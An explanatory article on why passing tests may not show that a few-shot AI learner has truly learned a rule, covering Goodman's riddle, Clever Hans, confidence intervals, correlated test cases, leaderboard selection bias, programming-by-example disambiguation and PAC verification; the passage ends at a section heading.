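# Verifying competence in systems that learn from few examples

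## Few-shot learners and why a passed test can mislead

A few-shot learner is an AI system that learns a new task from a small number of examples, usually after large-scale training on other material. These examples, called *demonstrations*, might be five customer complaints, each paired with the department that should handle it, or three recordings of a person folding a towel. The system then receives a *test case*, a new input for the same task, and an evaluator scores the answer. The evaluator usually wants to know whether the system will keep giving right answers on inputs that nobody has tried, and a good score alone is not enough to establish that.

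### Kinds of few-shot learner

*In-context learning* puts the examples in a language model's prompt and leaves the model's weights, the numbers set by training, unchanged. *Few-shot fine-tuning* changes the weights by briefly training the model further on the examples. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) did this with 2 to 128 examples, going over them 40 times. *Meta-learning* trains a system on many small tasks so that it needs only a few examples of the next one.

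*Program synthesis from examples* searches for a program that reproduces the demonstrations. A language model can supply the candidates. *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* (Parab, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using a language model. Searching among hypotheses about the rule reached roughly human performance, while generating a program directly did notably worse. In *robot imitation*, a person performs a task a few times, often by steering the robot's arm, and the robot's controller learns to repeat the task when the objects have moved.

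These systems differ in what an evaluator can inspect. An evaluator can read a synthesised program line by line, but can't read the rule a language model follows after a prompt in the same way, and mostly has to infer it from the model's answers.

### One demonstration, many rules

Suppose the only demonstration is 2 → 4. Adding two, doubling and squaring all give that result. A second demonstration, 3 → 6, rules out adding two and squaring, but doubling still fits, as do infinitely many less obvious rules.

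| Rule | At 2 | At 3 | At 4 | At 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 14 |
| x² | 4 | 9 | 16 | 144 |
| 2x | 4 | 6 | 8 | 24 |
| 2x below 10, otherwise 0 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| 2x + (x − 2)(x − 3) | 4 | 6 | 10 | 114 |

The rule in the bottom row is made by adding to 2x any multiple of (x − 2)(x − 3), which equals zero at both demonstrations. A test at 4 exposes that rule, but adding a multiple of (x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) instead produces a rule that passes the new test too. The cut-off rule is harder to rule out because it passes every test on numbers below 10, however often they are repeated. A test at 12 would expose it, but would not exclude "2x below 100, otherwise 0". The rules that a set of tests can exclude therefore depend on where the tests lie, and adding more tests in the same range doesn't check the rest. Cut-offs occur in practice, as when a system doubles short numbers correctly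 but garbles long ones.

Language models can infer rules that fit the examples but are wrong. In *MatheMagic* (2025), models had to infer an altered rule of arithmetic from examples. When the researchers applied the rules from the models' explanations to those examples, they mostly got the right answers, but the rules seldom matched the true one.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the general form of this puzzle in the mid-twentieth century and called it the "new riddle of induction". In the emerald version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, every emerald examined before some time *t* is green. Goodman defines a thing as "grue" if it was examined before *t* and is green, or was not examined before *t* and is blue. Every emerald examined before *t* is therefore both green and grue. These observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds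 are grue" equally, but the first implies that the next emerald examined after *t* will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue. The cut-off rule has the same structure as grue, with a number in place of the date.

Goodman argued that "grue" can't be rejected just because its definition mentions a date. In a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before *t*, otherwise green), "green" is the word that needs a date in its definition. His own solution was that people prefer "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning they have used it in many more past predictions. Philosophers have not settled on this or any other solution, and *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) says the problem has gone 70 years without a widely accepted one.

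Entrenchment depends on human habits, and a machine may have different ones. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) connects Goodman's problem to image-recognition networks, which pick up features that people cannot make sense of. Such a network may have its own equivalent of "grue". Whatever leads a learner to prefer one rule over another that also fits the data is called *inductive bias*. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that every step from seen to unseen data depends on this bias, because logic alone forces no connection between the two.

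### Two claims that need different tests

"It has learned to double" is a claim about one rule, while "It can learn any rule of the form ax + b from two demonstrations" is a claim about a *task family*, the range of tasks over which the evaluator wants to vouch for the system. Within that family two demonstrations are enough, since 2 → 4 and 3 → 6 force a = 2 and b = 0. The cut-off rule is excluded only by the assumption that the rule belongs to this family. The evaluator still has to find out whether the system makes the same assumption.

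To test the claim about doubling, the evaluator keeps the demonstrations fixed and varies the inputs, especially near the edges of the range where the system will have to work. To test the claim about the family, the evaluator samples many rules from it, supplies fresh demonstrations for each and counts how many the system learns. A thousand correct answers about doubling count as only one success in this second test. A system that learns 95 out of 100 rules may still have failed to learn the one that a particular user needs.

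*Performance* is the observed score on a test, and *competence* is the ability the test is meant to measure. A *shortcut* is an unintended rule that fits the examples, and often the tests, but fails elsewhere. A case is *out-of-distribution* when it comes from a different range than the training cases or the demonstrations.

All four appear in the experiments by Mosbach and colleagues. One task was to decide whether one English sentence follows from another. A model can take a shortcut by answering "yes" whenever the two share their words, but this fails on a pair such as "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" and "The judge thanked the lawyer". The researchers therefore scored their models on ordinary pairs and also on an out-of-distribution set that other researchers had built to catch word-matching. They gave models of up to 30 billion parameters (adjustable weights) 16 demonstrations in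 the prompt, and repeated the test with ten different draws of examples. On one of the two datasets for this task, only the largest model did well on the out-of-distribution set, and only in four of the ten draws. Whether this model could learn the task from 16 examples therefore depended on which 16 it was given. These are old models, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but testers still need to vary the demonstrations as well as the test cases.

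### Clever Hans

The standard example of a test passed for the wrong reason is Hans, a horse who lived in Berlin in the early 1900s. His owner, a Mr. von Osten, had trained him to answer questions by tapping a hoof, and he seemed to read, count, add, know the calendar and recognise musical notes. In 1904 the psychologist Carl Stumpf and others investigated and found no deliberate signalling, nor any involuntary aid of a kind then known. Von Osten was sincere, and strangers sometimes got right answers from Hans too.

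In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes the controlled experiments that came afterwards. He alternated between tests in which the questioner knew the answer and tests in which the questioner didn't, so that nobody could blame the failures on fatigue or a strange setting. With numerals on cards, Hans was right in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 when nobody present did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 problems right, compared with 29 of 31 when the experimenters repeated them knowing the answers.

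The remaining question was how the answer reached Hans. When he wore large blinders, he answered correctly in 2 of the 35 tests where he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 where he could. Earlier trials with smaller blinders were less clear. In 39 of those 108 tests, nobody could tell whether he had looked around the edge. He got 72% of these right, compared with 24% of the 25 tests where he plainly had not seen the questioner. Von Osten counted the doubtful tests as unseen, which gives the horse a score of about 53% without visual help. That looks like a real but imperfect ability.

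The cue was a movement of the head. Questioners bent forward slightly after asking, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up very slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst could make the horse fail by holding still and make him tap any number by moving on purpose.

The rules "stop when the head jerks" and "stop at the right number" give the same answer whenever the questioner knows the right number, just as doubling and the cut-off rule agree below 10. Harder sums, more spectators or more honest ones would not have shown which rule Hans was following. Pfungst had to find a condition in which the two rules gave different answers, and to do that he needed at least a vague suspicion of where the help came from. Controls can also fail. In a calendar test meant to exclude outside knowledge, Hans got 4 of 14 dates right, but it turned out that his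 keeper had been standing there and knew the days in question.

### When a competent system fails

The opposite mistake is to take a failed test as proof that the ability is missing. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of infants, who drop their toys as though they knew nothing of gravity. Yet they stare longer at an unsupported object floating on a puppet stage than at one resting on a surface. They therefore have some grasp of falling, and poor control of their hands is one plausible reason they drop their toys anyway.

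Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured the same effect in 13 openly available models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They tested each ability in a more and a less demanding way. In the demanding grammar test, they asked the model which of two sentences was more correct; in the easier one, they compared the probabilities it assigned to each. In the demanding analogy test, the model had to write out the answer; in the easier one, they compared its probabilities for a fixed set of options. Models generally scored better on the easier tests, but this advantage tended to shrink as model size increased. This relationship with size was statistically significant in three of the four domains, all except trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. An evaluator who used only the demanding tests would have underrated the small models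 most.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) lists side demands as one of three factors that can hide competence. The second is too little computation, since the same model can fail a problem when it must answer at once and solve it when it may write out intermediate steps. The third is interference inside the network. Small networks that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) had already formed a general method while memorised answers were still lowering their test scores. Millière and Rathkopf also warn against denying competence merely because a machine's method differs from the human one. An unfamiliar algorithm that works on all numbers is competence at addition, whereas a lookup table of sums is not, because it fails on numbers it doesn't contain.

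The problem persists in more recent systems. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) found in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* that accuracy could overstate models' competence on puzzles in text form and understate it on the same puzzles presented as images.

A defender can explain away any failure as a side demand, so Millière and Rathkopf set two conditions: the demand must actually lower the score, and it must be independent of the ability in question. Experiments can test the first condition. Firestone gives the example of the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky, whose teachers used sign language in case the vocal tract had been the obstacle to speech. Nim still did not acquire the grammar, which strengthened the case that he lacked the ability. The second condition is open to dispute. When language models did worse on letter analogies in a scrambled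 alphabet, Lewis and Mitchell took this as a sign that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy, while Webb and colleagues blamed the need to count positions. Whether counting is part of the ability depends partly on what we decide the word "analogy" should cover, and it is better for an evaluator to decide that before the test than after it.

### Why few examples make verification harder

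Few-shot learners are harder to verify than other learning systems because their examples carry so little information. Take a task with only 20 possible inputs, each of which needs a yes or a no. There are 2²⁰ possible rules, a little over a million, and four demonstrations leave 2¹⁶, or 65,536, that fit perfectly. Real tasks have vastly more than 20 inputs. More demonstrations would rule out more of the possible rules, but models do not always make good use of them. In *MatheMagic*, most models given the rule in words and no examples could beat a model given 512 examples and no rule. GPT-5 was an exception, scoring 87.7% from the examples alone and 83.7% from the stated rule.

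When several rules fit the examples, a few-shot learner's choice among them depends mostly on its earlier training. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes in-context learning as a way of activating knowledge that the model already has. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 models demonstrations in which two features predicted the label equally well, then checked which feature the models followed on new cases. The models had clear preferences. For example, they strongly favoured the sentiment of a text over its punctuation.

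Most users would want that preference, and no system could learn from a handful of examples without preferences of this kind. But the evaluator did not put it there and may be unable to find out what other preferences came with it. With an ordinary classifier, the evaluator can often inspect the thousands of labelled cases that shaped it and hold some back for testing. A large language model's training data may be unavailable even when its weights are free to download. Hu and Frank had to enter "unknown" for the amount of training text behind one of their model families and for the exact cutoff date of two. Two of their test sets were public before any of the models' training data ended. They could accept this because they were comparing test formats and had no strong reason to think that earlier exposure would favour one of them. That reasoning does not help an evaluator who wants to vouch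 for the score itself. Even when a test case clearly lies outside the range of five demonstrations, the evaluator often cannot check whether it also lies outside the model's training data.

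## How much a limited number of test cases can prove

When an evaluator can't inspect a system's training data or the rule it follows, the main evidence left is a count of right and wrong answers. Statistics sets exact limits on what this count can prove if the test cases are drawn at random from the cases that matter and the results are independent, meaning that one result doesn't help predict another. Results in few-shot tests often aren't independent, but the limits are easiest to see when they are.

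### A test with no failures

Suppose a system fails on an unknown share *p* of cases. It gets one random case right with probability 1 − p, and *n* independent cases right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After a perfect run, the evaluator wants to know how large p could be before such a run becomes implausible. With the usual threshold of 5%, the answer is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

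The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so this limit is roughly 3/n. After 50 successes out of 50, the exact limit is 5.8%, or about one failure in every 17 cases. It takes 299 successes in a row to show that the failure rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%.

The 95% confidence attached to this limit describes the method. If the true failure rate were above 5.8%, the system would pass all 50 cases less than 5% of the time. The chance that the rate is below 5.8% also depends on how plausible the various rates were before the test, so it need not be 95%. The evaluator must also fix n in advance. Adding cases until the figure looks good invalidates the guarantee, unless the evaluator uses a sequential test like those roboticists use to stop trials early.

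### A test with some failures

The Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934, extends the same reasoning to tests with failures. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which a result this good or better would have only a 2.5% chance. For *k* failures in n cases, that is the p_U that solves

Σ C(n, i) · p_Uⁱ · (1 − p_U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025, summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i cases fail. The lower limit is the rate at which k or more failures would have a 2.5% chance. With 5 failures in 50 cases, the interval runs from 3.3% to 21.8%. A measured accuracy of 90% is therefore compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 78% and 97%.

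An evaluator who only needs an upper limit can put the whole 5% on that side. With k = 0 the equation then becomes the one for a perfect run. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses this one-sided limit to bound the failure rate of a language model that acts as a judge. A single failure raises the limit considerably:

| Test cases | Upper limit, no failures | Upper limit, one failure |
|---|---|---|
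| 10 | 25.9% | 39.4% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

Error bars on language-model scores usually come from a simpler formula based on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies using the normal curve for large samples. For a score *s* on *n* questions, it gives s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n). At 50 out of 50 the square root is zero, so the formula implies that the system is certain never to fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the formula is also unreliable for imperfect scores. They simulated tests of systems whose true accuracy they knew and counted how often the intervals contained it. With 100 questions, the formula's nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and the rate was lower still for smaller tests.

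Bowyer and colleagues don't recommend Clopper–Pearson either, because its intervals are usually wider than necessary. They prefer either the Wilson interval, which is a corrected version of the normal formula, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. For 45 right answers out of 50, Wilson gives 79% to 96%, which differs little from the Clopper–Pearson interval. Clopper–Pearson is still safer for someone issuing a guarantee, because its coverage never falls below the stated level, and some certificates for AI systems use it for that reason.

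### Several cases from one task

All the test cases for one few-shot task share the same demonstrations, so a system that infers the wrong rule from them will probably fail most of the cases. Random inputs can still count as separate pieces of evidence about that one task, but mostly not about a whole family of tasks.

Let ρ be the correlation between the scores on two cases from the same task. It is 0 when the shared task makes no difference and 1 when the system always gets either all of a task's cases right or all of them wrong. If each score has variance *v*, then *m* independent scores have a total with variance mv. Correlation adds ρv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, which brings the variance of the total to mv(1 + (m − 1)ρ). An evaluation with n cases, m from each task, is therefore only as precise as one with

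n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. Take 20 tasks with 15 cases each and a correlation of 0.5. The divisor is 1 + 14 × 0.5 = 8, so the 300 cases are worth about 38. Writing more cases for the same tasks would hardly help, because even an unlimited supply would be worth only 20/0.5 = 40 independent cases. The evaluator needs more tasks.

If the system gets all 300 cases right, the simple formula puts the failure rate below 1%, while 38 independent cases would only put it below about 8%. But a perfect run has no variation from which to estimate ρ, so the evaluator has to get the correlation from elsewhere. Counting whole tasks instead of cases avoids this problem. If the system makes no errors on 20 tasks, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it would make errors on at most 13.9% of such tasks when given 15 cases of each. This claim is weaker than the one about 300 cases, but it only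 requires the tasks to be independent.

In practice the correction can be large. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends "clustered" standard errors, which estimate the correlation between cases from the test results themselves. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, which treats the questions as independent. Precision grows with the square root of the number of cases, so DROP's questions gave only as much precision as about a ninth as many independent questions would. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10.

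Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked such predictions on real results. GSM-Symbolic is a set of school mathematics problems made by changing the details in fixed templates. When Qiu tested a small mathematics model on 100 problems from 100 templates, the score varied between draws with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With 100 problems from only 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, and naive 95% intervals contained the true score 51% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, whose software tasks come from 12 code repositories, the typical correlation within a repository was only about 0.04. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a value of ρ measured on one benchmark applies to another, or even that a value measured on one model applies to the next.

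Clustered standard errors also need a fair number of clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, they produced intervals that were too narrow on small tests, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage. Qiu proposes estimating ρ beforehand, from earlier systems' results or from a pilot with at least 15 sources. With 10 templates, this brought the coverage of the 95% intervals back to 93%.

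### Thousands of tasks from the same few images

Researchers in few-shot image recognition have long reported narrow confidence intervals by generating many tasks from one dataset. Each task might use five classes, with five labelled images per class to learn from and another 15 per class to classify, for a total of 100 images. Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oops, I Sampled it Again* that these tasks reuse the same images. The test portion of DTD, a collection of textures, has 840 images, so 600 tasks use each one about 70 times on average. Without reuse, there are only enough images for eight tasks.

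The usual confidence intervals correctly describe how results would vary if someone drew new tasks from the same 840 test images in DTD, a texture dataset. Readers tend to apply them to textures in general, which requires treating the images themselves as a random sample. For one method on DTD, the margin was ±0.5 points when tasks could reuse images and ±4.5 when they could not. On Quickdraw, which has 7.7 million test images, the usual intervals were wider than those without reuse, because 600 tasks used only a small fraction of the images.

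Wide intervals make it hard to say which of two methods is better, but the evaluator can recover some precision by giving both methods the same tasks and analysing the difference on each. A task that is hard for one method is usually hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out. In 135 comparisons made without reusing test data, Lafargue and colleagues found that comparing the methods' separate intervals was conclusive in 57 and pairing was conclusive in 94. In one comparison, on pictures of traffic signs, the conventional analysis and the paired one without reuse gave opposite rankings, both statistically significant.

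### The best of many scores

The limits above assume that the evaluator chose the system before seeing any scores. Suppose that twenty systems all have a true accuracy of 80%, that each takes its own test of 50 cases, and that someone reports only the highest score. A single system has about a 5% chance of getting 45 or more right. The chance that at least one of the twenty does is 63%, and the expected top score is 90%. The top scorer is no better than the others, so its expected score on a fresh test is 80%. The effect is smaller with longer tests, and with 500 cases each, the expected top score is about 83%. It is also smaller when all the systems take the same test, because an easy or hard set of cases tends to raise or lower all their scores together.

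The same thing happens on public leaderboards. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the overstatement by repeatedly resampling the tasks and ranking the models again. Across 14 benchmarks, the top scores were between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 systems and 500 tasks, the correction lowered the two leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the correction.

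Selection inflates scores more when the test is small and one developer reuses it many times. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions, and kept each rewrite that scored better on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on questions not used in the selection. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points above. GEPA, a widely used program for improving prompts automatically, had the same problem. When it used 16 questions to improve a prompt for sorting bank customers' queries, it reported a gain of 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2. Testing the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in Hu and Tang's loops, but single estimates were still typically off by about 6 points.

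### True few-shot learning

Choosing the best of several prompts can mislead even when the reported score is accurate. Someone who tries a dozen prompts on a thousand labelled cases may find one that really is better, and its score on fresh cases will confirm that. But the system's accuracy came from using a thousand labelled cases, even if the prompt shows only five, and a user with only those five could not have found that prompt.

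*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) distinguishes "true few-shot learning", in which a system's designers make every choice using only the few examples, from "tuned few-shot learning", in which they also use other examples. To measure the difference, Perez and colleagues gave nine models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families five examples of each of 41 kinds of fact, such as people's birthplaces, with about 12 candidate prompts for each kind. Cross-validation chooses among the prompts by hiding each example in turn and testing how well the model predicts it from the other four. Prompts chosen this way or by a related method scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt on average. For most model sizes, cross-validation had only a 56% chance of beating a prompt picked at random.

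Some of that gap may be luck, because Perez and colleagues identified the best prompt by its score on the test cases themselves. They found a similar pattern in ADAPET, a fine-tuning method that led a standard language benchmark at the time. ADAPET averaged about 77% when its training settings were chosen on a large validation set, but about 73% when they were chosen using 32 examples. The lower score put it behind an older method that it had seemed to beat. ADAPET's lead had clearly depended on the extra labels, but the new ranking is uncertain too, because the older method's published score did not come from the same strict procedure.

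These models are long out of date, and newer ones may be less sensitive to the wording of a prompt, but developers still tune few-shot systems on large labelled sets. *LAMP* (2026) describes a way to adapt image-and-text models using four labelled images per class. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, the method beat a simpler baseline by 5 to 7 points when its settings were chosen using a validation set of 540 images per class. With one validation image per class, the selection procedure fell back on the baseline in 19 of 20 trials. A few-shot score is therefore hard to interpret without a count of all the labelled examples that influenced the system's design. Perez and colleagues recommend reporting that count, disclosing every prompt considered, and running the final test only once.

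### Which tasks the evaluator samples

An evaluator can avoid all these errors and still sample the wrong tasks. In meta-learning, the evaluator can draw test tasks from the same distribution as the practice tasks or from a different one. Setlur, Li and Smith (2021) argue in *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation* that most benchmarks of the time used a different distribution, while much of the theory assumed the same one. The miniImageNet benchmark, for example, builds its practice tasks from 64 classes of object and its test tasks from 20 others.

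Researchers built tests with matching distributions to see whether a mismatch between practice and test tasks affected the results. In one, each task was to sort shoes by a pair of attributes, and the researchers drew practice and test tasks from the same pool of pairs. The three best methods ranked in the reverse of their order on miniImageNet. Prototypical networks, which classify an image by its distance from the average of each class, led a method based on support vector machines by 3.6 points with only 50 practice tasks. On miniImageNet, the support vector method led by 1.5 points. A company whose new users resemble its old ones should therefore not choose a method from the same table of results as a company that expects entirely new kinds of object.

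The number of classes also limits what a benchmark can show, even though 20 classes yield 15,504 different sets of five, enough for thousands of tasks. Setlur and colleagues compared two methods on random draws of 20 classes. The true difference between the methods, measured over 120 classes, was half a point. They ran 20,000 tasks for each draw, which left almost no noise from the choice of tasks, yet the worse method won in 15% of the draws. In a similar experiment on a larger benchmark, the winner flipped in 20% of draws with 20 test classes and in none with 160. Recombining classes did not add new ones, and classes were the limiting factor here, as templates were in Qiu's experiment.

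### The next case must come from the same source

Every formula above assumes that the test cases are a random sample from a larger collection, and its result describes that collection. Miller calls the collection a "super-population", a hypothetical, infinite set of questions from which the test questions were drawn. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is accuracy on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is accuracy across the broader population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they also depend on which questions happened to enter the set. Generalized accuracy still covers only similar questions, and no calculation on the scores can establish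 that a future user's questions will be similar.

Suppose a system that should double every number doubles only those below 10 and answers 0 to everything else. After it answers correctly on 299 random numbers below 10, an evaluator can soundly conclude that its failure rate on such numbers is below 1%. But if one in ten of the numbers it later receives is 10 or more, it will fail on at least a tenth of its work. To guarantee performance after such a change, the evaluator has to make assumptions about how the new cases differ from the old ones, or about the rule itself.

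## What theory says about verifying a learned rule

An evaluator who knows something about the possible rules can learn far more from each test than one who only counts right answers. The clearest case is *programming by example*, a form of program synthesis that Excel's Flash Fill uses to transform text. Flash Fill searches only programs in a restricted language, so software can work out which rules still fit the examples and which inputs would distinguish between them.

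### Inputs that separate two rules

Suppose a user wants to shorten a column of names and types one example, "Jane Smith → J. Smith". Both "first initial plus last word" and "first initial plus second word" fit this example. The two rules agree on every two-word name, so a thousand more of those would not distinguish them. But the first rule turns "Mary Ann Lee" into "M. Lee", and the second turns it into "M. Ann". Researchers call such an input a *distinguishing input*.

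Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010), in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, used a constraint solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver first finds a program P₁ that fits the examples. It then searches for a second program P₂ that also fits the examples but gives a different output from P₁ on some input x. The user supplies the right output for x, which eliminates at least one of the two programs, and the search starts again. If the solver proves that no such P₂ exists, every remaining program behaves exactly like P₁. P₁ is then the intended rule, provided the tool's language can express that rule.

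*User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015) reports that as many as 10³⁰ programs can fit a few examples. A tool can still store them because they share parts. If 100 descriptions of where a piece of text starts and 100 descriptions of where it ends fit the example, two lists of 100 represent 10,000 programs. Mayer and colleagues' tool takes the top-ranked program, swaps its parts for highly ranked alternatives and runs the variants on the user's document. It then asks the user about the first place where the outputs differ. In a study with 29 people, these questions reduced errors without changing how long the work took, and no field needed more than five rounds of questions.

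The tool's questions are relevant because they come from the user's own document, but they can't cover ambiguities that don't appear there. If a column has no three-word names, a rule that mishandles them may go unnoticed until someone reuses the program on another file. The tool can also miss the intended rule because it compares only the best-ranked alternatives.

### How many examples isolate a rule

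Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, measured how many examples a helpful teacher needs. Each rule in a class has a shortest list of labelled examples that fits that rule and no other in the class. The *teaching dimension* of the class is the length of the longest of these lists. An evaluator who knows the intended rule can use its list as a test. If a system labels every example on the list correctly, and its rule belongs to the class, then it has learned the intended rule.

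Two tests are enough to verify a rule known to have the form "2x if x is below c, otherwise 0", where x and c are positive whole numbers. If c is 10, an output of 18 at x = 9 shows that c is above 9, and an output of 0 at x = 10 shows that c is at most 10. Finding an unknown threshold takes more tests. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) compares a teacher who gives two examples with a learner who has n. The learner's error shrinks roughly as 1/n with random examples and as 1/2ⁿ when the learner chooses which inputs to ask about.

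A short list of examples can sometimes identify one rule among billions. Suppose a complaint goes to the billing department exactly when it has two particular features out of 20. Two complaints that belong in billing but differ on all the other 18 features show that those 18 don't matter. Two that don't belong there, each lacking a different one of the required features, show that both are necessary. About 3.5 billion rules require some features to be present, require some to be absent and ignore the rest, and these four examples exclude all but the correct one. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* gives the general number of examples as min(r + 2, n + 1), for r relevant features out of n.

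Other classes are much harder to test. Goldman and Kearns describe one in which the first rule answers "yes" to every input, and each of the others answers "yes" to all inputs but one. A single test, at its exception, confirms any of the other rules, but confirming the first requires testing every input, because each test rules out only one of the others. An evaluator who can't rule out isolated exceptions therefore can't establish perfect correctness without testing every input, although a long run of successes on random inputs can still show that exceptions are rare.

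### Tests that could teach the rule

In 1983 the software-testing researcher Elaine Weyuker proposed that a test set is adequate only if it contains enough information to infer the correct program. Such a test set could also serve as a training set, so thorough testing can't require far fewer examples than learning does.

In the task with 20 possible inputs, each needing a yes or a no, four demonstrations leave 65,536 possible rules. Each further test halves that number, so isolating one rule takes 16 more tests, one for every remaining input. Fewer tests can be enough only if the evaluator has some reason to exclude most of the rules beforehand.

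The inference procedure may provide that reason. If a spreadsheet tool ranks "first initial plus last word" above every alternative, it can infer this rule from "Jane Smith → J. Smith" alone, and by Weyuker's criterion this one example is then an adequate test. The evaluator still has to justify the ranking, which raises Goodman's riddle again.

No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs agree on all inputs, so having the inferred program does not guarantee that we can check it against the intended one. *Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997) describes an apparent shift in research from ideal criteria to practical approximations, such as stopping once the tests have run every statement in a program. This stopping rule is of little use for a neural network, because a single input usually runs all the code.

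### Is the rule close to the best available?

Most users can tolerate a rule that is occasionally wrong. In the theory of *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a rule whose error rate is at most ε above that of the best rule in a given class. This takes on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² random labelled cases, where d is the class's *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs to which its rules can assign every possible pattern of yes-or-no labels. The class of all rules on 20 inputs has d = 20, while the class of rules that differ from a fixed rule on at most one of those inputs has d = 1.

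A person who buys a finished model may have much less data than that. In the lecture *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, Shafer (2026) gives the example of a seller who offers a model with 80% accuracy. The buyer can check the 80% with about 1/ε² random cases, however complicated the class of rules is. Finding out whether 80% is good is harder, because another rule in the class might reach 95%. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues introduced *PAC verification* for this problem in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2020). An honest seller must be able to convince the buyer with probability at least 1 − δ. A dishonest seller, even one with unlimited computing power, must have at most a δ chance of passing off a rule that is more than ε worse than the best.

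Suppose the model approves loans for everyone above some income, and the seller claims that no cut-off can err on fewer than 20% of applicants. As proof, the seller identifies two groups, each containing 20% of applicants. The first consists of low earners who would repay, and the second of people who earn at least as much as anyone in the first group but would default. Any cut-off that approves someone in the first group also approves everyone in the second, so every cut-off is wrong about everyone in at least one group. The buyer only has to check on a modest sample that both groups are as large as the seller claims.

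For rules made of d such thresholds, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a buyer can verify a rule with only about √d cases, though the guarantee then allows twice the best error rate plus ε. They also constructed a class for which verification takes about as many cases as learning, so a seller's help doesn't always reduce the amount of data the buyer needs.

Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, proved a limit on the savings. For any class of VC dimension d, a buyer who wants a guarantee that holds for every possible distribution of cases needs at least on the order of √d/ε² random cases. A simplified version of the argument uses d inputs that the rules can label in any pattern. If every label is a fresh coin toss, even the best rule is wrong half the time, whereas some rule is perfect if each input has a fixed label. The buyer can't tell these situations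 apart until the same input turns up twice. This typically takes about √d draws, for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 are more likely than not to share a birthday.

With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, and with constants and logarithms left out, the three tasks compare as follows:

| Task | Cases needed, in order of magnitude | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Measure one rule's error rate to within ε | 1/ε² | 400 |
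| Verify, with a seller's help, that it is within ε of the best | at least √d/ε² | 40,000 |
| Learn a rule within ε of the best | d/ε² | 4,000,000 |

An evaluator with a fixed standard, such as at most 5% errors, needs only the measurement in the first row. PAC verification is useful when a score of 80% could mean either that the system learned badly or that no system could do better on such noisy data.

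The buyer can also use a more basic kind of data than the seller. Some rules are believed to be hard to learn from random cases but easier for a seller who can look up the right answer for any input. The buyer can send the seller inputs to look up and hide among them some whose answers the buyer already knows, which exposes a seller who lies. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) later extended the theory with protocols for certain classes of yes-or-no functions.

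### Declining when the inputs have changed

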